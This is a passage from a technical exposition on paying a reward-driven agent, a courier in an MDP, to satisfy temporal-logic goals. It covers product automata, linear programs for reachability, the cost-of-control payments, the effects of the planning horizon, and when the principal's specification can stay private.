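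The program minimises although the shop wants the maximum probability, because the inequalities only stop the values from being too low. Setting every unknown to 1 would satisfy them too. Minimising finds the smallest values that no action can improve on. For the courier, the inequalities that matter are

$$x_{(r,q_0)}\ge x_{(p,q_1)},\qquad x_{(p,q_1)}\ge 0.9,\qquad x_{(p,q_1)}\ge x_{(r,q_1)},$$
$$x_{(r,q_1)}\ge 0.95,\qquad x_{(r,q_1)}\ge x_{(p,q_1)},$$

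and the solution is 0.95 for all three states. The courier attains it by going to the pick-up point, returning to the rest area and then taking the safer back road.

This plan needs memory because the courier must go from the rest area to the pick-up point on the first visit and take the back road on the next. If the courier had to fix one action for each place on the map, the best probability would be 0.9. In the product, the two visits to the rest area are different states, so a policy can give each its own action. A separate question is whether the courier also has to know the automaton's state, which matters when the shop wants to keep its specification secret.

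*PrIC3* (2020) characterises the highest probability as the least solution of the equations that set each state's value equal to the value of its best action. The equations can have other solutions because a courier with the parcel can shuttle between the pick-up point and the rest area forever. A value of 0.97 for all three states would satisfy them, for example, with each state's value supported only by another's. The equations have only one solution in the setting of *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019), where every policy eventually ends in success or failure, but the courier falls outside that setting because it can rest forever.

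The same ambiguity affects the choice of a policy. Shuttling always keeps a 0.95 chance available but never uses it, so a planner has to choose actions that also make progress towards $B$.

The probability can also come from counting how often the agent takes each action. Let $\lambda(z,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $z$, and let $g(z,a)$ be the probability that this action leads directly into $B$. The program is then

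$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{z\in S_r}\sum_a \lambda(z,a)\,g(z,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a\lambda(z,a)-\sum_{z'\in S_r}\sum_a P^{\times}(z',a,z)\,\lambda(z',a)=\alpha(z)\quad\text{for every } z\in S_r,
\end{aligned}
$$

with $\alpha(z)=1$ for the starting state and 0 for all others. The constraint says that the agent leaves a state as often as it enters it, counting the start as one entry. The counts cannot be negative. In the courier's best plan, "go", "return" and "back road" each have a count of 1, and only the last leads directly into $B$, so the objective is 0.95.

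Linear-programming duality guarantees that both programs give the same answer. The version with counts is more useful for incentive design because the principal can multiply each count by the action's price to get an expected payment.

Both programs take time polynomial in the size of the product. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that software often uses value iteration instead. Value iteration starts with 0 for every state outside $B$ and repeatedly replaces each of these values with the value of the best action. For the courier's starting state this gives 0, then 0.9, then 0.95, where it stays. In larger models the values may approach the answer without ever reaching it.

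Current software routinely answers questions of this kind. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) models a children's board game in which the players must collect all the fruit before a raven arrives. The model of the full game has about 22,500 states, and the software can compute the highest probability of winning and a strategy that attains it.

### How large the automaton can become

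The product has up to $|S|\cdot|Q|$ states, and $|Q|$ depends on the formula. Visiting ten places in a fixed order takes an automaton with eleven states, one for each number of places visited so far. Visiting them in any order takes 1,024, because the automaton has to record which places the agent has visited. *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas* gives $2^n$ as the smallest number of states for the formula ◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇pₙ.

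Some formulas need far more states. For a safety formula of length $m$, Kupferman and Vardi show that an automaton recognising every bad prefix needs at most $2^{2^{O(m)}}$ states and, for some formulas, at least $2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt m)}}$, where $O$ and $\Omega$ omit constant factors. Negating the formula turns bad prefixes into good ones, so the same bounds apply to co-safe formulas.

In a slightly simplified version of their example, a run consists of a list of codes with $n$ binary digits each, then a marker, then one more code. The formula requires the last code to be on the list. A deterministic automaton reads the run only once, and any code could follow the marker, so its state at the marker has to identify the whole list. There are $2^n$ codes and therefore $2^{2^n}$ possible lists, if order and repetition don't matter. With five digits, that is about 4.3 billion lists. The formula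 compares the codes digit by digit, so its length grows only with $n^2$.

Savas and colleagues allow only "syntactically" co-safe formulas, which may use next, until and eventually, but may apply "not" only to basic facts. This restriction does not prevent the explosion. Kupferman and Vardi's formula also uses "always", but a designer can write the simplified example with "until" instead. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) likewise observes that the doubly exponential lower bound for deterministic automata on infinite runs comes from a property that is both safe and co-safe.

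An algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the product can therefore be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. The 2019 polynomial-time result for goals of the form ◇p avoids this blowup because such goals need no automaton beyond the labels on the states. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) makes the same distinction for verification software, whose complexity is polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the size of the formula, but only linear in the size of the formula if its temporal operators apply directly to basic facts.

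The worst-case number of automaton states is unlikely to be a problem for a designer who only wants a few places visited in order. But if the formula compares later events with a long history, the designer should build the automaton and count its states before relying on the method.

### Formulas about endless behaviour

A Büchi automaton can handle formulas such as □◇p, whose truth cannot be determined from any finite prefix of a run. It accepts a run that passes through accepting states infinitely often. For □◇p, the automaton needs only two states, an accepting one that it enters whenever it reads p and another that it enters otherwise. The run r p c c c … passes through the accepting state only once, so the automaton rejects it.

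To find the highest probability of satisfying such a formula, a planner looks for sets of states where the agent can stay forever. An end component is a set of product states together with some of their actions. If the agent uses only those actions, it cannot leave the set, and it can get from any state in the set to any other. On the courier's map, the rest area and the pick-up point form an end component with the actions "rest", "go" and "return". The customer forms another with the action "stay". Inside an end component, the agent can visit every state infinitely often with probability 1.

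Once an end component containing an accepting state is reached, the formula can therefore be satisfied with probability 1. The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching such a component, so the linear program applies with these components as the set $B$. The courier starts in one, so it can satisfy □◇p with probability 1.

Some formulas make the automaton harder to build. No deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise ◇□r, which means "from some point on, always at the rest area". A nondeterministic one can guess when the final stay begins, but Tumova and colleagues note that nondeterministic automata generally can't be used with an MDP. The right guess may depend on chance events that have not happened yet.

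Deterministic Rabin automata avoid nondeterministic choices by using a more complicated acceptance condition, under which a run must visit one set of states infinitely often and another only finitely often. Their size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

Kalagarla and colleagues use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which allows one guess and is deterministic before and after it. In their example, a robot must settle in one of two safe cells and never enter an unsafe one. The automaton has three states and makes its guess when it commits to a safe cell. The product treats this guess as an extra action, so the optimisation can choose when to make it.

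After the agent reaches an end component, the principal must still get it to keep choosing the right actions there. The courier, for example, would rather rest than return to the pick-up point. Savas and colleagues do not argue for their restriction to co-safe formulas, but their method depends on it. Their offers stop once the agent reaches $B$ or $S_0$. They also add a tiny bonus to each payment to break ties, and the total of these bonuses stays small only if the expected number of paid steps is finite. Kalagarla and colleagues describe a similar condition in earlier work on undiscounted total costs, where the agent had to reach goal states that carried no further rewards or costs so that the total stayed finite.

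The restriction also excludes some objectives that would be cheap. The formula ◇□r is not co-safe, but it costs the shop nothing because the courier rests without payment. Nor is □¬unsafe ∧ ◇done co-safe, since the agent could still break the safety rule after finishing the task. A designer can replace it with ¬unsafe U done, which is co-safe but rules out unsafe behaviour only until the task is done.

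## The cheapest payments when the agent's rewards are known

Once the formula has been turned into a set $B$ of states to reach, the shop has to work out how much it would have to pay for each action and then which actions to pay for. The 2019 method of Savas and colleagues does this on the agent's MDP when the goal has the form ◇p, and on the product model for other co-safe formulas. The courier's goal ◇c needs only the original map, with $B$ containing the customer.

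### The price of one action

An agent wants to be paid for what it gives up, so the shop starts by computing what the courier could earn without any payments. Let $\bar V_n(s)$ be the most the agent can expect to earn from step $n$ to the end of its planning round if it is in state $s$ at step $n$. Let $\bar Q_n(s,a)$ be the same amount if the agent takes action $a$ first. Both follow from the values one step later:

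$$
\bar Q_n(s,a)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\bar V_{n+1}(s'),\qquad
\bar V_n(s)=\max_a \bar Q_n(s,a),\qquad \bar V_{N+1}(s)=0.
$$

The calculation starts at the last step, where only the immediate reward counts, and works backwards. This is called backward induction. The cost of control is the gap between the best action and the one the shop wants, plus a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$
\phi^{\varepsilon}_n(s,a)=\bar V_n(s)-\bar Q_n(s,a)+\varepsilon .
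$$

It applies to the states in $S_r$, from which the agent can still reach the target. In all other states the cost is 0. For a courier that plans two steps at a time, and with $\varepsilon$ left out, the numbers are:

| Place | Action | $\bar Q_2$ | $\bar Q_1$ | Cost at step 2 | Cost at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest area | rest | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest area | go | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 | 3 |
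| Pick-up point | return | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick-up point | deliver | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 | 5 |

The costs are the same in every planning round because the rewards don't change. For a myopic agent, the cost is the best reward available in the state minus the reward of the desired action, plus $\varepsilon$.

The comparison at step 1 can use unpaid values even though the courier also counts the payments it expects later in the round. An offer of 2 for delivering at step 2 only makes delivering as good as returning, which earns 2 anyway, so being at the pick-up point is worth 2 to the courier with or without the offer.

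### Why each payment needs a little extra

Suppose the shop offers a myopic courier exactly 2 for going. Going and resting are now both worth 3, so the courier has no reason to prefer either. In 2020, Savas and colleagues pessimistically assumed that if any of the agent's best policies misses the principal's goal, the agent follows such a policy. Under this assumption, the courier rests.

Any payment above 2 works, but a payment of exactly 2 doesn't, because it only produces a tie. There is no cheapest working offer, since the shop can always offer slightly less and still stay above 2. If payments had to be in whole cents, the cheapest working offer would be one cent above the tie.

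When all of the agent's best policies reach the goal, the agent is assumed to follow the one that costs the principal most. In the 2020 paper's example, one action always reaches the target, and another reaches it half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The principal offers 2 for each action, and the agent is indifferent between them. The certain action costs the principal 2. The uncertain one costs 4 on average, because the principal pays for every attempt and the agent needs two on average, so the agent is assumed to choose it. The principal can avoid this by offering money for only one of the two actions.

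The extra $\varepsilon$ makes the wanted action the agent's only best choice. Savas and colleagues show that the principal can keep the total of these extras as small as it likes. It takes a plan that would be cheapest without them and counts the expected number of steps $T$ that the agent spends in $S_r$. To overpay by at most $\bar\varepsilon$ in total, it sets

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{T}.$$

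A courier that goes and delivers spends two steps in $S_r$, so a shop willing to overpay by one cent in total would add half a cent to each payment. The argument works only if $T$ is finite, and Savas and colleagues show that there is always a cheapest plan with finite $T$.

A farsighted agent could delay arriving to collect more bonuses. The 2019 design therefore keeps paying $\varepsilon$ per step after the agent arrives, until the end of that planning round. This bonus should go to an action that the agent would choose there anyway, although the paper lets the principal attach it to any action. A bonus on a clearly worse action wouldn't tempt the agent, so it would still lose bonuses by arriving. The courier doesn't have this problem because its only option at the customer is to stay.

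### The price of a whole round

The payments over a planning round add up to a simple expression. At step $n$ the principal pays, on average,

$$\bar V_n(S_n)-R(S_n,A_n)-\bar V_{n+1}(S_{n+1})+\varepsilon .$$

The value $\bar V_2$ is subtracted at step 1 and added back at step 2, and the same happens at each later step. Only the value at the start survives, since $\bar V_{N+1}=0$. For a round that starts in state $s$, this telescoping sum gives

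$$
\text{expected payment}=\bar V_1(s)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N}R(S_n,A_n)\Big]+N\varepsilon .
$$

If the agent reaches the target before the round ends, it can choose any actions for the remaining steps, and the rewards from those steps also count toward the sum.

The two-step courier could earn 6 by resting twice, so $\bar V_1(r)=6$. Going and then delivering earns it 1 + 0 = 1, so the shop must pay 6 − 1 = 5. The payments in the table also total 5, with 3 for going at step 1 and 2 for delivering at step 2.

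No other offers could induce this plan for less. The courier can ignore all offers and earn 6, so the plan it chooses must bring in at least 6 in rewards and payments. The plan's own rewards come to 1, so the shop must pay at least 5. Apart from the $\varepsilon$ terms, the courier ends the round with what it would have earned by resting, and the shop keeps the rest of the delivery's value.

A myopic courier makes the same trip for a total payment of 4 because it considers only the current step. The shop pays it 3 − 1 = 2 for going to the pick-up point and 2 − 0 = 2 for delivering. The courier with a two-step horizon sees at the rest area that its best reward at the next step will be 2 at the pick-up point instead of 3, so it wants 1 more. The myopic courier suffers the same loss but notices only after it has moved. It ends the two steps with 1 in rewards and 4 in payments, a total of 5,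 which is 1 less than it would have earned by resting for both steps.

### The step number as part of the state

Looking further ahead doesn't always make an agent more expensive, because the principal can also choose when to pay. For a courier that plans three steps at a time, the costs of control are:

| Action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, from the rest area | 3 | 3 | 2 |
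| Deliver, from the pick-up point | 8 | 5 | 2 |

If the courier leaves at step 1 and delivers at step 2, the shop pays 3 + 5 = 8. If it rests first, leaves at step 2 and delivers at step 3, the shop pays 3 + 2 = 5. The shop pays the most, 2 + 8 = 10, if the courier leaves at step 3, because it then starts a new round at the pick-up point with three steps ahead of it.

Waiting lowers the cost because the courier gives up every rest it had planned for after the delivery, and at the end of the round none remain. For any horizon of $N \geq 2$ steps, the cheapest plan lets the courier rest until two steps remain and costs 5. Leaving at once costs $3N-1$, which is 29 when $N=10$.

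The shop therefore can't set the price of an action from the agent's location alone. Savas and colleagues add the step number to the state, so each state becomes a pair $(s,n)$, where $n$ runs from 1 to $N$ and returns to 1 when the agent begins its next round. The product model similarly adds a record of progress toward satisfying the formula. A principal with a general co-safe formula needs both the step number and this record.

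The problem does not penalize delay, so a shop that specifies only ◇c gets the late delivery. If it wants the parcel to reach the customer within two steps, it has to specify c ∨ ○c ∨ ○○c, where ∨ means "or". With a three-step courier, this raises the price from 5 to 8.

### Choosing which actions to buy

Every action in the expanded model now has a price. Let $x^\star$ be the highest attainable probability of reaching $B$. The principal looks for a policy that attains $x^\star$ at the lowest expected total price. The linear program reuses the counts $\lambda$, the probabilities $g$ of entering $B$ directly and the marker $\alpha$ of the starting state from the program for the highest probability:

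$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{z\in S_r}\sum_a \lambda(z,a)\,\phi^{\varepsilon}(z,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{z\in S_r}\sum_a \lambda(z,a)\,g(z,a)=x^\star,\\
& \sum_a\lambda(z,a)-\sum_{z'\in S_r}\sum_a P(z',a,z)\,\lambda(z',a)=\alpha(z)\quad\text{for every } z\in S_r,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $P$ stands for the transition probabilities of the expanded model. The objective is now the expected payment, and the first constraint fixes the probability of success.

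On the map with two risky roads, this constraint can raise the shop's payments. A shop that wants ◇(p ∧ ◇c) can have the courier deliver straight from the pick-up point, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or return and take the back road, which succeeds with probability 0.95. Suppose the courier is myopic and gets no reward for taking the back road. The direct plan costs 4, with 2 for going to the pick-up point and 2 for delivering. The other plan costs 5, with 2 for going to the pick-up point, nothing for returning, which the courier prefers anyway, and 3 for taking the back road. The constraint requires the shop to choose the second plan, so it pays 1 more to raise the probability of success by five percentage points.

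Minimising one quantity subject to a condition on another often requires a randomised plan. If the shop accepted a success probability of 0.925, it could choose between the two plans with equal probability and pay 4.5 on average. Randomising isn't needed when the principal requires the highest attainable probability, because every action that lowers the chance of success is ruled out and the principal only has to find the cheapest plan among the remaining actions. This matters because an agent with a single best action in each state doesn't randomise.

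The program can nevertheless return counts that look like a random policy. Savas and colleagues give an example with three states. From $s_0$ the agent can only move to $s_1$. From $s_1$ it can move back to $s_0$ for free or on to the target $s_2$ at a price of 1. One optimal solution has these counts:

| State | Action | Count in one optimal solution | Count with the fewest steps |
|---|---|---|---|
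| $s_0$ | move to $s_1$ | 2 | 1 |
| $s_1$ | move back to $s_0$ | 1 | 0 |
| $s_1$ | move on to $s_2$ | 1 | 1 |

In the first solution, the agent goes back once on average before it moves on. The price is still 1 because going back is free. Both actions in $s_1$ have a positive count, but if the principal pays for "move back", the agent circles between $s_0$ and $s_1$ forever and the probability of success drops from 1 to 0.

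A second linear program removes such loops. It keeps all the constraints of the first, requires the total price to equal the minimum just found, and minimises the total number of steps, $\sum\lambda(z,a)$. The last column of the table shows the result. In any solution of the second program, every action with a positive count brings the agent closer to the target with some probability, so the principal may pick any of them.

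The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some action with a positive count always led the agent back to the same state without ever reaching the target. The agent could then drop that action and use its others in that state in the same proportions as before. It would succeed just as often in fewer steps, so the original number of steps could not have been the minimum.

The same argument shows that the second program is partly a precaution. With $\varepsilon>0$, every step in $S_r$ costs at least $\varepsilon$, so the first program would already rule out a loop like the one in the example. But $\varepsilon$ is meant to be tiny, and a numerical solver with limited precision could easily miss the difference, whereas the second program counts each extra step as a full unit.

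In each state and at each step of the round, the principal offers the cost of control for the action the chosen policy prescribes and nothing for the others. It repeats the same schedule every round. Once the agent reaches the target, or a state from which it can no longer reach the target, the principal offers nothing from the next round on.

### How the computing time grows

For goals of the form ◇p, the running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP. Savas and colleagues measure this size in the 2020 paper by the number of possible transitions, which are combinations of a state, an action and a next state that has positive probability. The courier's original map has five transitions.

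The expanded model has $N$ times as many states, and the backward induction takes $N$ passes over the map, so the time also grows with the planning horizon $N$ itself, not just with the number of digits needed to write it. For a manufacturer that plans a year day by day, the model becomes 365 times larger, which linear-programming software can handle if the original model is of moderate size. With a horizon of a million steps, the model would probably be too large. For other co-safe formulas, the number of automaton states multiplies the size again.

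Having no spending limit makes the problem easier, because the principal only has to find the cheapest way to the goal. Zhang and Parkes proved their version, which has a fixed budget, NP-hard by relating it to the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit into a bag. With that limit, the principal has to choose in a similar way among the behaviours it could buy.

### Two experiments on a grid

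Savas and colleagues tested the method on two small examples because they considered it well established that software can solve large linear programs. In the first, a myopic agent starts in the bottom left corner of a 5 × 5 grid, and the principal wants it to reach the top right corner. The agent can move in four directions, every move succeeds, and a move into the boundary leaves the agent where it is. The reward for each move in each square is a random whole number from 0 to 9.

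Without payments the agent moves back and forth between two squares forever. The payments lead it to the target:

| Path | Steps | Payment (without $\varepsilon$) | Payment per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Cheapest | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |

The price of a move is the best reward available in the square minus the reward for that move. The longer path is cheaper because it follows the agent's preferences more closely, and its two extra steps add little to the price if their rewards are close to the best available. Including the bonuses, the total is $9+10\varepsilon$.

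The 25% saving comes from a single random set of rewards. A grid of this size also has 70 shortest paths between opposite corners, and their prices generally differ. The experiment illustrates that the cheapest path need not be the shortest, but it gives little evidence of how much a principal would typically save.

In the second experiment, the agent plans four steps at a time, and the principal wants it to visit A, then B, then C, written ◇(A ∧ ◇(B ∧ ◇C)). The agent earns 2 for moving to the top left square and 5 for moving to the top right one. Without payments, it takes a route along the top of the grid. The payments lead it to take a lower route that visits the three places in order. The principal pays $2+\varepsilon$ for the first move, to the right, and $\varepsilon$ for each later one, for a total of $2+13\varepsilon$.

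If the agent again starts in the bottom left corner, the telescoping sum explains the payment of 2. The agent could earn 2 in the first round by moving up four times to the top left square. It earns nothing in that round on the principal's route, so the principal must pay it 2.

At the third step the principal pays the agent to move down into the boundary, which wastes a move. The agent then begins its second plan on the square just to the left of B, from which it can't earn anything in four steps. Since $\bar V_1=0$ there, the principal owes it only the bonuses for that round. Without the wasted move, the agent would have begun the round on a different square, possibly one where it could earn more and would have to be paid more. As with the courier that rests before it leaves, the principal can save money through timing because the agent makes its plans at fixed moments.

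### When the assumptions fail

The method assumes that the principal knows the agent's rewards exactly. Since each payment exceeds the amount that would leave the agent indifferent by only $\varepsilon$, a small error in the assumed rewards can make the payment fail. If resting earns the courier 3.1 and the shop believes it earns 3, the courier turns down an offer of 2.01 for going, and the shop pays nothing and gets no delivery. If resting earns only 2.9, the same offer gets the delivery but is 0.1 too high. Because offering too little is worse than offering slightly too much, a shop that is unsure of the courier's rewards should offer more than its best estimate requires.

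The necessary margin is easy to find for a myopic agent. If each reward may be wrong by up to $\eta$, the best action may be worth $\eta$ more than the principal thinks and the wanted action $\eta$ less, so adding $2\eta$ to each payment is enough. With $\eta=0.1$, the shop would pay 2.2 instead of 2 for each of the two moves, or 4.4 in total. The problem is much harder for a principal that is choosing among quite different possible reward functions.

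Assuming the wrong planning horizon can be worse. Suppose the shop assumes the courier is myopic and offers a little over 2 each for going and for delivering, at every step until the parcel arrives, but the courier plans two steps at a time. In its first round it rests and then makes the paid trip, which leaves it at the pick-up point. For the second round, delivering would earn 2 in payment and then nothing. Returning would earn 2, and a new paid trip to the pick-up point would then earn 1 + 2 = 3, for a total of 5. So the courier returns and goes again in this and every later round. The shop pays a little over 2 every second step forever and never gets a delivery.

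The opposite mistake, overestimating the horizon, does less harm here. If the shop mistakes a myopic courier for one that plans two steps ahead, it pays 3 and 2 and gets the delivery for 5 instead of 4. This doesn't hold in general. An agent that looks ahead may accept a loss of 1 now for a gain of 5 at the next step without any payment, so a principal that overestimates the horizon would offer only $\varepsilon$, which a myopic agent would refuse. Savas and colleagues suggest future work on inferring the horizon and on designs that don't require this inference.

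The principal also has to know the transition probabilities. The payments needed to control a myopic agent don't depend on these probabilities, so an error in them affects only the choice of path. If the agent looks further ahead, the payments depend on them too.

Finally, the principal pays if and only if the agent takes the action, so the principal must be able to see the action and the agent must believe the promise. The method reduces the need for trust by dividing the money between the steps. The two-step courier would also go and deliver if the shop offered nothing for going and slightly more than 5 for delivering, and the total would be the same. But if the shop then broke its promise, the courier would be at the pick-up point with 1 and could earn only 2 more by returning, for a total of 3 instead of the 6 from resting. With offers of 3 and 2, the courier can return after being paid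 for the first step and still end up with 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. Because each payment covers its own step, the courier loses only the bonus if the shop breaks its promise about the next one.

If the shop can't see the courier's action and learns only whether the parcel has arrived, it can pay on arrival. When delivery succeeds with probability 0.9, a myopic courier needs an average payment of 2, so the shop would offer 2/0.9, or about 2.22, on arrival. The expected cost is the same if the courier cares only about the average payment, as the model assumes.

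### Tasks that never end

For an endless task such as □◇p, "visit the pick-up point again and again", the shop's total payment is infinite under every schedule that satisfies the formula, so comparing totals doesn't show which schedules waste money.

Minimising the average cost per step, the usual approach for endless processes, doesn't suit this task because the courier can visit the pick-up point less and less often. If it visits around steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it satisfies □◇p, and the average payment per step tends to zero.

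Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, proposed to divide by the number of completed tasks instead. They consider formulas of the form □◇π ∧ ψ, where π marks the event that completes a cycle, such as a visit to the pick-up point, and ψ is any other LTL formula. With $c(s,a)$ as the cost of an action and $C_T$ as one plus the number of cycles completed by step $T$, the average cost per cycle is

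$$
J=\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T}c(S_t,A_t)}{C_T}\right].
$$

Here "lim sup" is the highest level that the average keeps returning to in the long run. If the shop takes $c$ to be the cost of control, a myopic courier that keeps going and returning costs the shop an average of 2 per cycle, because the shop pays for "go" but not for "return".

To test the measure, Ding and colleagues simulated a robot with ten locations and three kinds of action, which cost 1, 5 and 10. The robot had to keep picking up items forever, dropping off each one before picking up the next. The product of the map and the automaton had 130 states, of which the robot could reach 31. The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula and improves it repeatedly. One starting policy had an average cost of 330 per cycle, which the algorithm reduced to the optimum of 62.4. It needed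 only two or three improvements from every starting policy they tried. All these policies satisfy the formula with probability 1, so the formula alone would not have distinguished the optimum from the policy it started with.

The algorithm finds the best policy only under certain conditions and may otherwise stop at a worse one. *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Svoreňová, Černá and Belta, 2013) removes this restriction and gives an optimal solution for all of LTL. It first reduces the model to the states that complete a cycle, so that each cycle becomes a single step and the standard methods for average cost per step apply. The resulting lowest-cost cycle may not satisfy other parts of the formula, so the controller alternates between making progress on the formula and following that cycle.

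In both papers the designer chooses the robot's actions, and the costs are things like time, energy or fuel. Two difficulties arise when the costs are payments to an agent. Ding and colleagues assume that every action has a positive cost, so a robot that never completes a cycle has an infinite average. But a resting courier costs the shop nothing, apart from $\varepsilon$, so a schedule without any visits would have an average of 0, and one with a visit every thousand steps would look as good as one with a visit every other step. The requirement □◇p excludes the schedule without visits but allows the one with rare visits. If the shop wants frequent visits, it has to add its own charge for each step that passes.

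The other difficulty is the model of the agent. A courier that goes and returns forever earns 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 every two steps, including the payment, but would earn 6 by resting. It accepts each trip because it never looks far enough ahead or back to see the loss. This is more plausible for a courier that makes one delivery than for one that loses 1 on every trip for years.

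## When the agent has to be told the specification

For the objective ◇c, the shop's offers depend only on the courier's location and the step of its planning round, both of which the courier knows. For ◇(p ∧ ◇c), the shop computes its offers on the product model, so a payment can also depend on the automaton state, which is the shop's record of the courier's progress. On the map with two risky roads, for example, the action the shop wants at the rest area depends on whether the courier has already visited the pick-up point. The courier can plan around such offers only if it knows which ones will apply.

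A principal may prefer not to tell the agent its aim. Savas and colleagues (2019) asked when it can withhold the aim and still get the behaviour it wants.

### Two kinds of offer

An ordinary offer $\gamma_t(s,a)$ depends on the state, the action and the step, as in "3 for taking the back road at step 3". A progress-dependent offer $\gamma_t((s,q),a)$ also depends on the automaton state $q$, as in "3 for taking the back road if you have been to the pick-up point". An ordinary offer contains no condition on the past, so the principal can announce it without mentioning a formula.

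The 2019 incentive problem allows only ordinary offers, but the method for general co-safe formulas produces progress-dependent ones. Savas and colleagues conclude that a principal who uses the computed offers unchanged must share the automaton, and therefore the principal's objective, with the agent. This is unnecessary for goals of the form ◇p, which need no automaton.

### A task that ordinary offers cannot secure

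Savas and colleagues give a four-state example in which the two kinds of offer lead to different results. The principal wants the agent to visit B and later C, written ◇(B ∧ ◇C), and the agent plans three steps at a time.

| State | Label | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | A | $a_1$ | 1 | $s_0$ with probability 0.2, $s_1$ with 0.4, $s_2$ with 0.4 |
| $s_0$ | A | $a_2$ | 0 | $s_3$ |
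| $s_1$ | A | $a_1$ | 0 | $s_1$ |
| $s_2$ | B | $a_1$ | 0 | $s_0$ |
| $s_3$ | C | $a_1$ | 0 | $s_3$ |

The agent starts in $s_0$ and can never leave $s_1$ or $s_3$. To succeed it has to take $a_1$ until it reaches B, return to $s_0$ and then take $a_2$. Taking $a_2$ too early leads to C without a visit to B. Taking $a_1$ again after the visit risks ending up in $s_1$. If $x$ is the best probability of success at the start, then

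$$x=0.4\cdot 1+0.4\cdot 0+0.2\,x,$$

which gives $x=0.5$.

At the first two steps the principal wants $a_1$ whenever the agent is in $s_0$. By the third step, the agent may be in any of these situations:

| State at step 3 | Has the agent visited B? | Probability | Action the principal wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | no | 0.04 | $a_1$ |
| $s_0$ | yes | 0.40 | $a_2$ |
| $s_1$ | no | 0.48 | none can help |
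| $s_2$ | yes | 0.08 | $a_1$, the only one available |

The first two rows have the same state and the same step, so an ordinary offer has to be the same for both. The agent remembers whether it has visited B, but nothing it can earn depends on that, so the same action is best in both cases.

If the principal pays for $a_2$ at step 3, the agents in the second row succeed immediately. Those in $s_2$ return to $s_0$ at step 4, when a new planning round begins, and the principal can then pay them for $a_2$ too. Those in the first row fail because they go to C without having visited B. The total probability of success is 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.48.

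If the principal wants $a_1$ at step 3 instead, an agent in the second row gets stuck in $s_1$ with probability 0.4. This lowers the probability of success by 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16, to at most 0.34. If the two actions tie, the probability is at best between 0.34 and 0.48, because the agent would randomise in the same way whether or not it had visited B. Paying for $a_2$ earlier gives 0.40 at step 2 and 0 at step 1. No schedule of ordinary offers therefore achieves a success probability of 0.5.

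The paper gives 0.46 as the upper limit when the principal pays for $a_2$ at step 3, but the probabilities in its diagram give 0.48. The difference may come from subtracting the whole 0.04 in the first row from 0.5. Only half of it should be subtracted, since an agent in that position would have succeeded half the time anyway. The conclusion still holds because 0.48 is also below 0.5.

Keeping the specification secret makes little difference in this example. Backward induction gives prices of 1.64, 1.2 and 1 for $a_2$ at the three steps of a round, while the agent takes $a_1$ without payment. With progress-dependent offers, the principal pays about 0.55 on average and succeeds with probability 0.5, compared with about 0.57 and 0.48 for the best ordinary offers. Many principals would accept that difference to keep the specification secret. But the 2019 problem requires the highest attainable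 probability of success, so the ordinary offers don't solve it.

### When ordinary offers are enough

Savas and colleagues give three conditions, each of which guarantees that the principal can keep the formula private. The most general requires that, under the plan the principal induces on the product model, the agent can arrive at each state at each step with at most one automaton state. The state and step then determine the agent's progress, so the principal can announce the progress-dependent offer for that automaton state as an ordinary offer.

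The plan for the two risky roads meets this condition. The courier is at the rest area without the parcel at step 1, goes to the pick-up point, and is back at the rest area with the parcel at step 3, so the shop can pay for "go" at step 1 and for "back road" at step 3. Breakdowns happen by chance, but they never bring the courier back to the rest area. If "go" sometimes failed and left the courier where it was, the courier could be at the rest area at step 3 with or without the parcel, and the shop would have the same problem as in the four-state example.

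The second condition is that the outcome of every action is certain. The plan then produces a single run, so the agent's location and automaton state are known at each step. The dates in the schedule replace the automaton, which makes the schedule only as reliable as the model. Suppose a courier plans several steps ahead, but a storm missing from the model keeps it in the rest area for two steps. The offer for step 3 then sends it down the back road without the parcel, and it can't come back. A progress-dependent offer would still have sent it to the pick-up point.

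The third condition is a myopic agent. The principal watches the run, updates the automaton itself and announces offers one step at a time. In the four-state example, it would offer a little over 1 for $a_2$ once the agent had visited B, and nothing for $a_2$ before that. The agent only has to compare the current offers. This works only if the principal can choose each offer after seeing the run so far. If the principal had to fix the whole schedule in advance, it would face the same conflict at step 3 even with a myopic agent.

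The three conditions are sufficient. Savas and colleagues do not claim that any of them is necessary, and two small changes to their example show that none is. Suppose first that the principal wants two visits to B, written ◇(B ∧ ○◇B). The agent can still be in $s_0$ at step 3 whether or not it has already visited B, but the principal wants $a_1$ in both cases. The agent's own rewards don't depend on the automaton state, so neither does the incentive needed to induce an action, and one ordinary offer works in both cases.

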